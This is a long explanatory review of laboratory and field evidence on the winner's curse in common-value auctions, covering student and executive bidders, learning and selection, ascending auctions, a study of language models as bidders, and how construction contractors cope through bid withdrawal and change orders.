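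A bidder who goes bankrupt in a series of auctions loses both her present balance and the profits she could have made in later rounds. Limited liability should also make people bid more aggressively in small groups than in large ones, but participants bid more aggressively in large groups. The simulation is less conclusive on its own because it assumes that rivals bid correctly, and the participants' actual rivals did not.

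Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, tested the explanation with new auctions. The participants were undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology, who agreed to work at $10 an hour to cover any losses they could not pay. They also took part in a second auction at the same time, which gave them other income and made bankruptcy unlikely. Only one person had to work, for about an hour, to cover a loss of $8.

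Lind and Plott ran two experiments with buyers, each with seven bidders and ε = $30. Winners lost an average of $1.67 per auction in one and $3.60 in the other, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them about $11 and $9. Three further experiments removed bankruptcy by making the participants sellers. Each of the seven had an item of unknown value. The seller who asked the lowest price sold her item at that price, and the others kept theirs and received their items' value in cash. A seller who asked too little still received money, but less than if she had kept the item. On average, sellers lost in this sense in two of the three experiments. In the other, several participants tried to collude.

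These results are strong evidence against limited liability as the main cause, but weaker evidence that the curse lasts. Buyers lost money in 16 of their first 20 auctions, by about $8 on average, but in only 6 of the remaining 17, when the average winner earned about a quarter of the equilibrium profit. The clearest case of persistence comes from sellers who lost money in 8 of their last 10 auctions, but their average loss in those was about three cents, which may have been too little for them to think very hard about.

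Of the four models that Lind and Plott compared, equilibrium bidding fitted the bids best, although it implies that winners should not lose money. Differences in how much buyers shaded their bids may explain the losses. On average, buyers bid about $23 below their signals. With seven bidders and ε = $30, the break-even correction is $22.50 and the equilibrium correction is almost $30. The average buyer therefore shaded roughly enough to break even, and far more than a naive bidder would. But buyers who shaded less were more likely to win, and the buyer with the highest signal won only 23 of the 37 auctions. Winners tended to have high signals and to shade less, and the average correction was too small to offset both.

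In 1998, Cox, Dinkin and Smith ran a version of their auctions with full liability, which Kagel describes in his survey. They restored every bidder's balance before each round to a level so high that she could not go bankrupt even by bidding well above her signal. Across all their data, this made no significant difference to bids. Among experienced participants, excluding sessions in which anyone had gambled with a negative balance, bids were higher under full liability, the opposite of what Hansen and Lott's argument implies. Kagel cautions that participants may have taken the full-liability auctions less seriously because the experimenters, to save money, paid out on only a few of them.

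Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, found that people overbid even though they never came close to bankruptcy. They paired 24 students at random in each round and rolled dice to give each student an amount between $0.00 and $9.99. The prize was worth the average of the pair's two amounts, and each bidder saw only her own. Each student started with $15, and nobody's balance fell below $11.92.

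In equilibrium, each bidder in this auction bids half of her number, whatever her attitude to risk. Risk aversion lowers her bid because the prize is uncertain and raises it because she might lose the auction, and with two bidders these effects cancel out. A student who saw $2.00 should therefore have bid $1.00. Her break-even bid was $1.50, because her rival's number would average $1.00 if it was lower than hers. Holt and Sherman fitted a line to the bids, and it implies that students who saw $2.00 bid more than $2.00 on average. Students with high numbers also bid too much, but their bids generally left them a profit. Risk aversion alone can't explain this pattern, but Holt and Sherman could explain it by combining moderate risk aversion with a failure to allow for what winning implies about the rival's number.

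Participants might also have bid recklessly because they felt the experimenters expected them to take part. Holt and Sherman note that James Cox and Vernon Smith reported fewer losses in 1992 when bidders had a "safe haven" alternative, especially among experienced participants. Kagel disputes that pressure to take part caused most of the winner's curse. It may have contributed, since people in a laboratory have little else to do. The return of overbidding in larger groups is harder to explain by this pressure, because participants had as much reason to feel it in small groups.

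### Paying for the thrill of winning

The jar auctions could not distinguish students who had misunderstood the problem from those who knowingly overpaid because they enjoyed winning. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which the mistake leads to bids that are too low.

Charles Holt and Roger Sherman designed an experiment in 1994 in which a single buyer makes an offer to a seller who knows the item's value. A naive buyer overlooks that sellers of poor items are more willing to accept a low offer, so she may offer too much. But she also overlooks that raising her offer would attract better items. When this second error matters more, she offers too little and misses profitable purchases, which Holt and Sherman call a "loser's curse". A buyer who enjoys winning should offer more than the most profitable amount, whether a naive buyer would offer too much or too little.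 In their later article, Holt and Sherman report that offers were closer to the naive model's predictions, which are too high in some versions of the task and too low in others.

Kagel thinks this rules out the thrill of winning as the cause of the curse. The experiment does show that people make the underlying mistake even when the pleasure of winning would push them the other way. It can't show that the pleasure of beating rivals plays no part in auctions, because its buyers had no rivals. The fall in revenue after the lowest signal was announced is some evidence against that explanation. Bidders who knew what the item was worth and added a few dollars for the pleasure of winning should have raised their bids after the announcement, as bidders do in equilibrium.

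### Language models as bidders

Several research groups have since used language models in place of students. In the working paper *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran common-value auctions in which every bidder was a separate copy of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. In first-price auctions, the winner lost money on average at every group size tested, and lost more in larger groups.

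| Bidders | Winner's average profit | Auctions with a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% |

The prompt contained the rules and a description of how the computer would draw the value and the signals. Under its instructions, the model had one chance to bid, and its top priority was to maximize its expected profit. The model then wrote a plan of up to 100 words, followed by its bid. The prompt did not include any explanation of what winning implies about a signal. These were single auctions without feedback, and in this respect they resemble the jar auctions more than Kagel and Levin's sessions.

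The model may have made a simpler mistake than neglecting selection. In the common-value setting that Shah and colleagues describe, the item is worth between $20 and $29, and a signal can be wrong by up to $20 in either direction. If the auctions in the table used these figures, the item was worth $24.50 on average, and a loss of $5.55 means that the average winner in a group of seven paid about $30, more than the item could be worth. A bidder with a signal of $45 can tell from the range stated in the prompt that she should not bid $30, without any contingent reasoning. Kagel and Levin avoided this ambiguity about the cause of overbidding by calculating the lowest and highest possible values for each participant.

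Shah and colleagues compare GPT-4o's losses with human losses of $1.68 in groups of four and $3.68 in groups of seven, which they attribute to Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment. However, the students in that experiment made profits in small groups, and their average loss in large groups was much smaller than $3.68. Both GPT-4o and the students did worse in larger groups, but the sizes of their losses are not comparable.

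The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-mini, in groups of three. GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, reasons at length before it answers. It bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount in sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew what the item was worth to her. In first-price auctions with common values, its bids deviated from the benchmark by 30% on the study's scale, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. More reasoning evidently reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

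These percentages are only a rough guide. The equilibrium formula in the paper's appendix holds only for signals at least ε inside both ends of the range of values, and no signal can meet that condition when the range is $9 and errors can reach $20. The GPT-5-mini figure is also based on only 30 bids, and stronger models have appeared since.

Shah and colleagues separately tested whether GPT-4o learns from feedback. Over 15 rounds, they gave each copy a record of its past values, bids and profits, along with all the bids from earlier rounds. Its average deviation from the first-price equilibrium was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. The size of these deviations matches the model's results in private-value auctions, where there is no winner's curse, so this test did not address whether a language model would learn to avoid the curse after seeing its own losses.

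## Bidders who return for many sessions

Before their first experiment, John Kagel and Dan Levin expected real payments and full results to end the winner's curse quickly. They later wrote that this forecast "could not have been more wrong". But people who came back for another session did better than novices, and in small groups they made money. They may have learned to shade their bids more, or most of them may have bid sensibly from the start.

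In the earliest sessions, no reserves replaced bankrupt bidders, so the groups shrank. Profits could therefore recover even if nobody changed their bidding and the worst bidders were no more likely to leave than the rest. Suppose ε is $12 and everyone bids $7 below their signal. In a group of seven, the break-even correction is $9, so the winner loses $2 on average. If four people go bankrupt, the correction for the remaining three is only $6, and the same bids now earn the winner $1 on average. Later sessions used reserve bidders to prevent this, but the people who remained could still differ from those who had left.

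### Learning from other people's losses

Susan Garvin and John Kagel studied both influences in 1994. They recruited large numbers of novices for sealed-bid auctions and invited all of them to a second session. According to Kagel and Levin, the most aggressive bidders and those who had gone bankrupt declined more often than the others. The effect was strong in the data, although it had been far from obvious during the sessions.

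The remaining bidders also learned. They adjusted their bids in response to their own losses and, Garvin and Kagel found, to losses they would have made in the winner's place. Suppose an item is worth $150 and the winner had a signal of $160. A losing bidder who usually bids $4 below her signal can work out that, with the winner's signal, she would have bid $156 and lost $6.

A bidder in a group of six wins about one auction in six, so most of what she could learn comes from other people's results. She can learn from those results only because the experimenters publish the winner's signal, which an oil company would rarely see.

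### Separating learning from selection

Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, measured how much of the improvement came from each source. At Ohio State University, 251 students bid in groups of six, with ε = $15, so the break-even bid was $10.71 below a bidder's signal and the equilibrium bid was about $15 below it. The first session had 30 auctions for money, and the second, about a week later, had 36.

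Winners lost $2.47 per auction in the first week and earned $0.75 in the second. With equilibrium bidding, they would have earned about $4.25 per auction in both weeks. However, 37% of the students went bankrupt in the first week, and a quarter of all students did not return for the second.

Casari and colleagues tried several of the statistical methods economists use to correct such gaps, but none detected any selection. They suspected that their sample was too small for these methods to work. Because they had randomly varied how easily students could go bankrupt, they used that variation in a four-step test instead.

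1. Some students started with $10 and others with $15. Most also had an even chance of receiving an extra 50 cents after each auction in which they bid. Of those who had both the larger balance and the lottery, 20% went bankrupt, compared with more than 40% of the others.
2. The researchers estimated separately for these two groups how much bidders shaded their bids and how this changed with practice. They allowed for each bidder's current cash, sex, test scores and field of study.
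3. If bankruptcy had removed careful and reckless bidders equally, the two sets of estimates should have agreed apart from chance. They differed significantly, which meant that bankruptcies had distorted the picture of how people bid.
4. The researchers then treated the group with few bankruptcies as the better guide to how individuals learn.

They applied the same logic to the second session by varying the rewards for returning. Students on standard terms received $5 for attending each week. A "bonus" group received $20, but only after completing both sessions, and had to wait until then for half of their first-week earnings. In a third group, a random half of the students were offered $5 to return and the rest $15. Sixty percent of students on standard terms came back, compared with 96% of the bonus group. The second-week bids of groups with high and low return rates again differed by more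 than chance would explain.

In this experiment, bankruptcies made learning within a session look smaller, even though average bids improve when the worst bidders leave. The students with the most to learn lost their money before they had time to learn. In the group with few bankruptcies, women outside economics and business shaded their bids by an estimated $3.92 in the first auction and $10.42 in the thirtieth. In the group with many bankruptcies, the estimate for such women rose only from $6.37 to $8.44. Extra cash helped mainly by keeping people in the auctions. It had little direct effect on bids, since students who started with $15 bid only about 53 cents less than those who started with $10.

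Between sessions, selection did exaggerate learning. In the groups with low return rates, the same category of women appeared to shade by $3.35 more at the start of the second session than at the end of the first. In the bonus group, where nearly everyone returned, the increase was $1.29. Casari and colleagues conclude that selection accounts for a little over 60% of women's apparent learning between sessions and 75% or more of men's. Their estimates for men in the bonus group show slightly less shading in the second session, so selection could account for the men's entire improvement.

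These percentages are rough because the standard errors of the underlying estimates are mostly between 60 cents and $1.10, and the first-week and second-week figures come from partly different sets of students. The percentages also cover only the change between the end of one session and the start of the next. The average profits, which cover both sessions in full, are consistent with much more learning.

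| | Standard terms | Varied fee for returning | Bonus for returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who returned | 60% | 74% | 96% |
| Bankrupt students who returned | 48% | 56% | 88% |
| Average profit, first week | −$2.84 | −$1.89 | −$2.91 |
| Equilibrium profit, first week | $4.34 | $4.73 | $3.49 |
| Average profit, second week | $0.79 | $1.05 | $0.48 |
| Equilibrium profit, second week | $4.45 | $4.27 | $4.09 |

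The shortfall from equilibrium profit shrank by $3.52 per auction among students on standard terms and by $2.79 in the bonus group. The difference of 73 cents could easily be chance. Nearly everyone in the bonus group came back, including most of those who had gone bankrupt, so their improvement must be mainly individual learning. But in the second week, winners in this group still earned only 12% of the equilibrium profit, and a third of the winning bids were still above break-even.

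### Who overbids

Students who scored below the national median on the SAT or ACT, the American university entrance tests, were more likely to go bankrupt. Those in the bonus group still bid above the break-even level in the second session. A very high score made less difference than a low one. Only 9% of the participants scored below the median and 20% scored in the top 5% nationally, so the participants were probably better equipped for the task than most people.

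Women overbid more than men at first but did as well as men by the second session. Casari and colleagues had not expected the initial difference and could not explain it by test scores, field of study or risk aversion. They conjecture that the women had less experience of strategic competition.

Economics and business students, by contrast, did not catch up. They bid almost $3 more than comparable students in the first session and over $2 more in the second. First-year students in these subjects showed the same tendency as older ones, so the researchers attribute it to who chooses these subjects rather than to the teaching. One MBA student who asked on arrival whether this was the winner's curse experiment still went bankrupt in the fifth auction.

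### Bidders who can stay out

Bankruptcy removes overbidders only after they have lost money. Outside the laboratory, people can also decide not to bid, and poor bidders might be expected to stay away. In 2001, James Cox, Samuel Dinkin and James Swarthout tested such a market by offering participants a known payment, or "safe haven", as an alternative to bidding. The number of bidders in an auction therefore depended on how many people gave up the payment to enter. In *Barking Up the Right Tree*, Cox and Hayne cite this experiment and Kagel and Levin's as evidence that the winner's curse is common with seven bidders but not with three.

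In one design, used in the 1998 auctions by Cox, Dinkin and Smith, the experimenters restored every bidder's balance each round and paid out on only a few auctions. Casari and colleagues report that overbidding was significantly worse with this design than when participants were paid after every auction, perhaps because bidders give less attention to a loss that may never count. If so, protecting bidders from losses to keep the group intact may also remove much of what teaches them.

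*Common Value Auctions with Voluntary and Qualified Entry* (Casari and Cason, 2016) later tested more directly whether good bidders choose to enter. The experiment had high-stakes and medium-stakes auctions, each with five bidders, and a low-stakes task with no rivals. It compared three ways of filling the auctions: random assignment, free choice, and a rule that admitted only those who had earned the most so far. When participants could choose, those who were too optimistic about the items did not stay away. The share of overbidders was higher than under random assignment, and more people went bankrupt.

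The earnings rule reduced overbidding only slightly. This is weak support for an idea in the earlier article by Casari and colleagues, who saw merit in European procurement rules that make contractors prove themselves on small projects before bidding for large ones, because they thought such rules give firms time to learn and prevent costly bankruptcies. Casari and Cason tested a much simpler requirement, based on earnings within a laboratory session, so their result can't show whether years of supervised small projects would work better.

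### The most experienced bidders

Levin, Kagel and Jean-François Richard (1996) and Kagel and Richard (2001) studied "super-experienced" bidders. Kagel reports that, in sealed-bid auctions with ε = $18, these bidders earned an average of $3.37 per auction in groups of four, half the $6.77 they would have earned with equilibrium bidding. In groups of seven they earned an average of $0.76, about 20% of the equilibrium figure of $3.86. The $0.76 average has a standard error of $0.65, so it is not clearly different from zero.

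With experience, bidders had therefore stopped losing money on average, though in large groups they only about broke even, and winners still gave up between half and four-fifths of the available profit. They did better with ε = $30, where groups of four earned $8.45 of a possible $11.27, or 75%.

These results differ less in dollars than in percentages. With ε = $18, the shortfall was $3.40 in groups of four and $3.10 in groups of seven. With ε = $30, it was $2.82 in groups of four. If all bidders had bid about $3 more than the lowest possible value of the item, the averages would have been similar. Participants see that lowest value beside their signal, so adding a few dollars to it would be an easy rule to follow, but we can't tell from the averages whether individuals used it.

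Such a rule would explain why these bidders no longer had extra trouble in large groups. Among bidders with only some earlier experience, the shortfall had grown from $3.16 in small groups to $5.36 in large ones. Bidding a fixed margin above the lowest value avoids that increase, because the equilibrium bid in this design hardly depends on the number of rivals. The rule costs the winner a larger share of her profit in a large group only because there is less profit available.

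The remaining $3 was not a sensible response to other people's overbidding, since Kagel and Richard also found that the best reply to such rivals is still to bid one's own signal minus ε. But bidders earned so little either way that the mistake may have been hard to notice. In a group of seven, a winner who earns 76 cents on average sees a mixture of gains and losses, which makes it hard to tell that she could be earning $3.86.

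These figures also describe people who kept coming back, so they probably overstate what an average novice would achieve with the same practice. Casari and colleagues measured selection only between the first two sessions, so their data don't show how much of the difference between novices and super-experienced bidders comes from learning.

### Ascending auctions

In an ascending auction, bidders can correct their estimates as they watch rivals drop out. Levin, Kagel and Richard used a version in which the price starts at the item's lowest possible value and rises continuously. Bidders who drop out can't return, and everyone sees the price at which each rival leaves. The last bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out.

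In equilibrium, the bidder with the lowest signal leaves when the price reaches that signal, because if all her rivals left at the same moment, their signals would equal hers and the item would be worth that amount on average. Her exit reveals the lowest signal to the others, just as if the experimenters had announced it, and each of them stays until the price reaches the midpoint between that signal and their own. The signals in between add no further information when errors are evenly spread.

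Suppose an item is worth $150, ε is $12, and four bidders have signals of $142, $148, $153 and $160. The first leaves at $142, the second at $145 and the third at $147.50. The bidder with the signal of $160 wins at $147.50 and earns $2.50. In a sealed-bid auction, she could easily have bid $156 and lost $6.

The table compares average profits in the two kinds of auction, with the equilibrium profit in parentheses.

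| | Sealed-bid auctions | Ascending auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, 4 bidders, ε = $12 | −$1.32 ($5.01) | −$0.78 ($2.25) |
| Novices, 7 bidders, ε = $12 | −$3.75 ($2.76) | −$1.80 ($1.68) |
| Most experienced, 4 bidders, ε = $18 | $3.37 ($6.77) | $1.16 ($2.82) |
| Most experienced, 7 bidders, ε = $18 | $0.76 ($3.86) | $1.01 ($1.01) |
| Most experienced, 4 bidders, ε = $30 | $8.45 ($11.27) | $7.25 ($8.29) |

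Novices still lost money in ascending auctions, but much less. Losses were also smaller with ε = $6. With four bidders and ε = $24, novices roughly broke even in ascending auctions and made a small profit in sealed-bid ones.

The payment rule could explain part of the reduction, since the winner of an ascending auction pays a price set by her last rival rather than her own limit. But the rule alone would not have protected novices who ignored the information. With ε = $12, if everyone had stayed in until the price reached their own signal, the winner would have lost an average of $2.40 in groups of four and $6.00 in groups of seven. Actual losses were less than a third of these amounts.

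Information helped novices more when they did not have to infer it. When the experimenters announced the lowest signal before a sealed-bid auction, average profits were positive. In an ascending auction, the first exit reveals that signal only if the bidder who holds it leaves at the right moment and the others understand what her exit means.

Ascending auctions affected sellers' revenue much as announcing the lowest signal did. In equilibrium they bring higher prices than sealed-bid auctions, but with novices they usually brought lower ones. With the most experienced bidders and ε = $18, ascending auctions raised the price by $2.21 in groups of four. They made no significant difference in groups of seven, where the sealed-bid winners were still giving up most of their profit.

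### The right price from a simple average

Experienced bidders in ascending auctions did not follow the equilibrium rule, even when prices were close to the equilibrium level. Levin, Kagel and Richard estimated how bidders combined their own signals with the prices at which they saw rivals drop out. Under the equilibrium rule, the only dropout price bidders use is the first, but these bidders gave weight to the most recent one. As more rivals dropped out, they relied more on the latest dropout price and less on their own signals.

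The bidders behaved as though they were averaging their own signal with the signals of everyone who had left. In the example with signals of $142, $148, $153 and $160, the first bidder leaves at $142 and the second at $145, the average of $142 and $148. The third needs the average of the three lowest signals. The last exit price, $145, is the average of two of them, so she gives it a weight of two-thirds and her own signal, $153, a weight of one-third. She leaves at $147.67, only 17 cents above the equilibrium price.

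This rule doesn't require contingent reasoning, in which a bidder works out what winning would imply about her signal, because the low signals of departed rivals bring her average down as the auction proceeds. The rule works so well here because the errors are evenly spread, which keeps the average of several signals close to the midpoint between the lowest and the highest. With lopsided errors, the average and the midpoint could be further apart.

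Good results in an ascending auction are poor evidence that bidders understand the winner's curse. In ascending auctions with ε = $18, groups of seven earned exactly the equilibrium profit on average, but equally experienced bidders earned only a fifth of that profit when the bids were sealed.

### Carrying experience to another kind of auction

If bidders had learned the principle behind the correction, experience with either sealed-bid or ascending auctions should help with the other. Kagel tested this in 1995 and, according to Kagel and Levin, found that people who had practiced in sealed-bid auctions did better in ascending ones, but that practice in ascending auctions didn't help in sealed-bid ones.

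They attribute the difference to what each group had learned. Learning to bid more cautiously than one's own estimate suggests helps in both formats. But bidders trained in ascending auctions had learned to rely on seeing when rivals dropped out, which they couldn't do in a sealed-bid auction. They had to judge for themselves how far to lower their bids, which they had not practiced.

Kagel and Levin also tried to speed up learning by adding an insider, a bidder who knew exactly what the item was worth. They thought this competition might shock the others into bidding more carefully. Novices did not overcome the winner's curse any faster, even though they could now expect to win mainly when the insider thought the price was too high.

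## Construction executives in the laboratory and in their own trade

Construction contractors face the winner's curse at work. Several firms price the same building, nobody knows exactly what it will cost, and the lowest bid usually wins. A contractor who ignored this would keep winning the jobs whose costs she had underestimated. Dyer and colleagues therefore invited executives from Houston construction companies to bid in a laboratory. The executives averaged more than 20 years in the industry, but they earned no more in the experiment than economics students did.

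### The same auctions for students and executives

The researchers used offer auctions, which the lowest bidder wins, because contractors are used to them. They followed the standard laboratory design, with true costs between $50 and $250 and signals that could differ from the true cost by at most ε, which was $6, $12 or $24. The winner earned her offer minus the true cost. After each round, everyone saw all the results except the winner's identity.

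With four bidders and ε = $12, a bidder whose signal is $150 has to ask for $157.20 to break even on average. The equilibrium offer is about $162.

Three sessions used upper-level economics students at the University of Houston, nearly all of them new to such experiments. The fourth used five executives, all but one of whom had prepared bids for many years. Four people bid at a time. Each executive started with $20 and would have had to stop after losing it all.

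| | Rounds | Average profit | Equilibrium profit | Winning offers below break-even | All offers below break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, session 1 | 27 | −$1.36 | $6.03 | 85% | 67% |
| Students, session 2 | 34 | $0.18 | $4.43 | 53% | 45% |
| Students, session 3 | 35 | −$0.16 | $4.83 | 63% | 52% |
| All students | 96 | −$0.37 | $5.02 | 66% | 55% |
| Executives | 24 | −$1.01 | $5.42 | 67% | 49% |

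The executives showed little sign of improving over their 24 rounds, and neither did the students over theirs.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dyer and colleagues report a "strong and persistent winner's curse" with only four bidders. If that means bidders lost money, the evidence is weak. Average profit did not differ significantly from zero in any of the four sessions. The executives' average loss of $1.01 has a standard error of about $1.36, so bad luck could easily explain it.

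The shortfall in profit is much clearer. A 95% confidence interval for the executives' average runs from a loss of about $3.80 to a profit of about $1.80, while equilibrium offers would have earned $5.42 on the same signals. This calculation treats the 24 rounds as independent, but the same five people bid in all of them. If these five were bolder than most contractors, more rounds with them would not have revealed it.

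The comparison with students is also imprecise. The researchers found no significant difference in average profit, in how often the lowest signal won, or in how many offers were below the break-even level. But judging by the standard errors, they would probably have missed a true difference in average profit of less than about $3 per auction. The session is good evidence that long experience did not bring these executives close to equilibrium profits, but it does not show that experience made no difference.

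Lind and Plott pointed out that the doubts about limited liability in Kagel and Levin's auctions applied here too. The five executives together lost about $24 of their initial $100 in the auctions with four bidders. On average, they still had most of that money left to lose, though some may have had much less.

### More uncertainty and more rivals

The students lost less when ε rose from $6 to $12, made a profit when it rose to $24, and lost money again when it returned to $12. The executives lost more as uncertainty increased. The published averages imply that they lost about 13 cents per auction with ε = $6, 57 cents with ε = $12 and $2.77 with ε = $24.

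Regressions on individual offers showed that the students raised their offers more than the executives did when ε increased. Dyer and colleagues suspect that the students disliked risk and wanted more compensation for an imprecise estimate, while the executives cared little about risk at such small stakes. Because of these differences, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the two groups bid the same way, although they considered the similarities "much more striking than the differences".

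After the 24 rounds, two students with laboratory experience joined the five executives to make a group of seven. Everyone received a new balance of $25.

| | 4 bidders: average profit | 4 bidders: equilibrium profit | 7 bidders: average profit | 7 bidders: equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = $12 | −$0.57 | $5.08 | −$1.98 | $3.97 |
| ε = $24 | −$2.77 | $7.94 | −$3.22 | $4.11 |

Losses grew in the larger group, but by less than they would have if everyone had kept adding the same amount to their signals. With ε = $12, keeping that amount fixed would have raised the winner's average loss by $1.80, and the actual increase was $1.41. With ε = $24, it would have raised the loss by $3.60, and the actual increase was 45 cents. These comparisons don't adjust for luck in the draws, but the regressions also show that the executives asked for slightly more when they had more rivals, which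 was the right response but too small.

Students in earlier experiments had bid more aggressively when they faced more rivals. The contrast may mean that contractors had learned to be wary of crowded auctions. But Dyer and colleagues offer another explanation. The students had been making good profits in small groups before the groups grew, whereas the executives were already losing money and may have become more cautious to avoid bankruptcy.

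The executives asked for more than their estimated cost. If four bidders had each offered to do the job for their estimated cost with ε = $12, the winner would have lost $7.20 per auction on average, far more than the 57 cents the executives lost. In one of the models that Lind and Plott compared, a bidder wants a profit margin but overlooks that the winner tends to have the most extreme signal. In an offer auction with four bidders, she adds half of ε to her signal. If everyone does this, the winner loses an average of $1.20 with ε = $12 and $2.40 with ε = $24, which is fairly close to the executives' results.

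The model fits the seven-bidder auctions badly. It implies that everyone cuts their margin to two-sevenths of ε, which would produce average losses of $5.57 and $11.14. The executives did not cut their margins, and lost much less. They may have had some sense that winning against six rivals was dangerous, or thought of their margin as a normal markup and seen no reason to lower it.

### A public estimate that raised the price

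In the group of seven, participants also bid in a second market after the experimenters had announced the highest signal. The experimenters paid profits from only one of the two markets, chosen at random. In equilibrium, the announcement should have lowered the winning offer by $1.60, because public information intensifies competition. Over 11 rounds, it instead raised the winning offer by an average of $2.91.

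Kagel and Levin had found the same reversal in large groups of students, where the announcement seems to have warned bidders who had misjudged the item's value. The executives' result is less certain than the article suggests. The article describes the rise as significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test, but with 11 rounds the reported t-value of 1.87 corresponds to about 9%. The data are harder to reconcile with the predicted fall of $1.60, because chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time if that prediction were correct. But the size of the predicted fall is uncertain, because it was calculated before Colin Campbell, Kagel and Levin corrected the theoretical benchmark for such announcements in 1999.

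### Did the executives take it seriously?

Dyer and colleagues "emphatically" reject the objection that successful businesspeople had no reason to try hard for a few dollars and bid more or less at random. They report that the executives listened closely to the instructions, asked relevant questions and seemed keen to make as much money as possible. The executives' offers also followed their signals and moved in the right direction when uncertainty or the number of rivals increased, which random offers would not have done.

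This reply rules out random bidding but not limited effort, since an executive could follow her signal and add a markup without thinking hard. The researchers add that predicted earnings approached $100 for the three-hour session. That figure probably includes the $45 in starting balances, because equilibrium profits on the actual draws come to only about $35 per executive. The money may have been enough to hold their attention, but it was tiny compared with what they would risk on a building.

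The executives succeeded in their own trade, although a firm that consistently made the mistakes they made in the laboratory would have to change how it bid or go out of business. To find out how these firms survived, Dyer and Kagel returned to the Houston construction industry, where they interviewed executives and examined industry data. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (Dyer and Kagel, 1996) gives three reasons: contractors can get out of some bids that are too low, they have learned to evaluate jobs in ways that prevent many such bids, and their costs differ in ways that the laboratory auctions left out.

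### Withdrawing a mistaken bid

Winners in the laboratory had to accept any loss, but a contractor can sometimes withdraw a bid. Straw (2025), in *Bidding Blunder*, traces this to a 1900 US Supreme Court case in which a very nearsighted engineer had copied figures wrongly in the rush to finish a bid. The court held that the bidder should not be bound by such a slip, and most American jurisdictions have since taken the same view.

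Contractors usually back a public bid with a bond, which they forfeit if they refuse the job. Under a New York law described in NYSED's *Capital Construction Bids* (2009), a contractor can withdraw a mistaken bid without losing the bond, but the public body must learn of the mistake before it awards the contract and no later than three days after it opens the bids. Loulakis and Cullinan (2026), in *Can owners hold contractors to their erroneous bids*, report that contractors on federal projects have a well-established way to get out of a bid if they can prove the error, while state and local cases are harder to predict.

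Roads & Bridges' *Good at math?* describes a highway contractor whose subcontractor phoned minutes before the deadline to raise its price from $425 to $555 per cubic yard. The contractor did not enter the new price in its spreadsheet, so its bid was more than $450,000 too low. The highway department refused to let it correct or withdraw the bid. A court later ruled that the contractor could have its bond back because the omission resembled an arithmetic error.

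When the bids are opened, the low bidder also learns something she did not know when she chose her price. Suppose a job in the laboratory design costs $150, ε = $12, and four bidders with signals of $139, $148, $153 and $160 each add $6 to their signals. The lowest offer, $145, would lose $5. Once the winner sees the highest offer, $166, she can infer that her rival's signal was about $160 and that the job must cost at least $148. If she can still withdraw, she avoids the loss even if she did not anticipate what winning would reveal.

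The law generally restricts when contractors can withdraw a bid. According to *Mistakes in Bids*, withdrawal requires a clerical error that is clear from the bid or the papers used to prepare it. A wrongly added column of figures qualifies, but overestimating how fast a crew can drive piles does not, because that is an error of judgment. The winner's curse arises largely from errors of judgment, so formal withdrawal protects against only part of it. That protection still matters, because a firm that has left out a large item is especially likely to submit the lowest bid.

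Some bidders may get around the restriction. *On Auctions with Withdrawable Winning Bids* describes a strategy in which a bidder submits several bids and, after seeing the competition, withdraws any that are more aggressive than she needed to win. People sometimes use this strategy, but secretly, so nobody can easily tell how much protection it provides.

Harstad and Rothkopf (1995), in *Withdrawable Bids as Winner's Curse Insurance*, show that under some conditions rational bidders bid more aggressively when they can withdraw their bids. A contractor used to this protection might therefore bid too low in a laboratory that doesn't offer it, even if her usual bids are sensible. This could explain some of the executives' losses, but Dyer and colleagues did not test it by allowing withdrawals.

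### Renegotiation and subcontractors

A contractor who bids too low and keeps the job may still recover some of the loss. When plans change during construction, the client and contractor agree on "change orders" that alter the work and the payment. The trade publication GroundBreak Carolinas complains that general contractors try to make up for low bids by inflating change orders or pressing subcontractors to accept less. Subcontractors often do most of the work on a large building, so even a small cut in their prices can substantially raise the general contractor's profit.

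Subcontractors can also reduce a general contractor's risk before it bids. If a roofing firm commits to a fixed price, the general contractor no longer bears the uncertainty about the cost of the roof. If several general contractors receive the same quotation, they also have no reason to bid differently on that part of the job. But the roofing firms still have to estimate the cost, and the one that quotes the lowest price faces its own winner's curse.

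Change orders provide less of a cushion if contractors expect them. Suppose every bidder expects to earn an extra $50,000 from changes, and competition leads them all to lower their bids by that amount. The winner will then need the extra money to reach her intended profit. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007) found that bidders for highway paving contracts respond strategically to the prospect of changes, and that the costs of adapting contracts were an important influence on their bids. A low bid may therefore reflect expected changes rather than an underestimate of the original work.

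Renegotiation and change orders reduced losses but did not eliminate them. Everyone Dyer and colleagues interviewed had stories of projects that had lost large sums. They attributed these losses to measuring quantities wrongly, using bad pricing formulas, or misjudging labor trouble, subcontractors or the weather.

### Different firms have different costs

After hearing the instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" The question had no answer in the laboratory, where the job cost every bidder the same. In the trade, a contractor whose crews are busy may have to turn down other work to take on a project, while one with idle crews gives up little. The idle firm can therefore sensibly bid less, even if both expect the same material and labor costs.

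Cost differences between contractors weaken the winner's curse, because a contractor may win by having the lowest costs rather than the lowest estimate. If bids differed only because of costs that each firm knew, winning would not be evidence of an error, and bidders would not need to correct for selection.

Actual construction auctions seem to fall between the two extremes. In *Spatial Competition and Interdependent Costs in Highway Procurement*, Somaini studied highway auctions in Michigan, where a firm's distance from a project affects its costs. If costs were purely private, firms should bid more aggressively when they have rivals close to the site, but Somaini found no evidence that they did. A model in which firms share some uncertainty about costs can explain this, because a firm that beats a nearby rival then has more reason to think its own estimate is too low.

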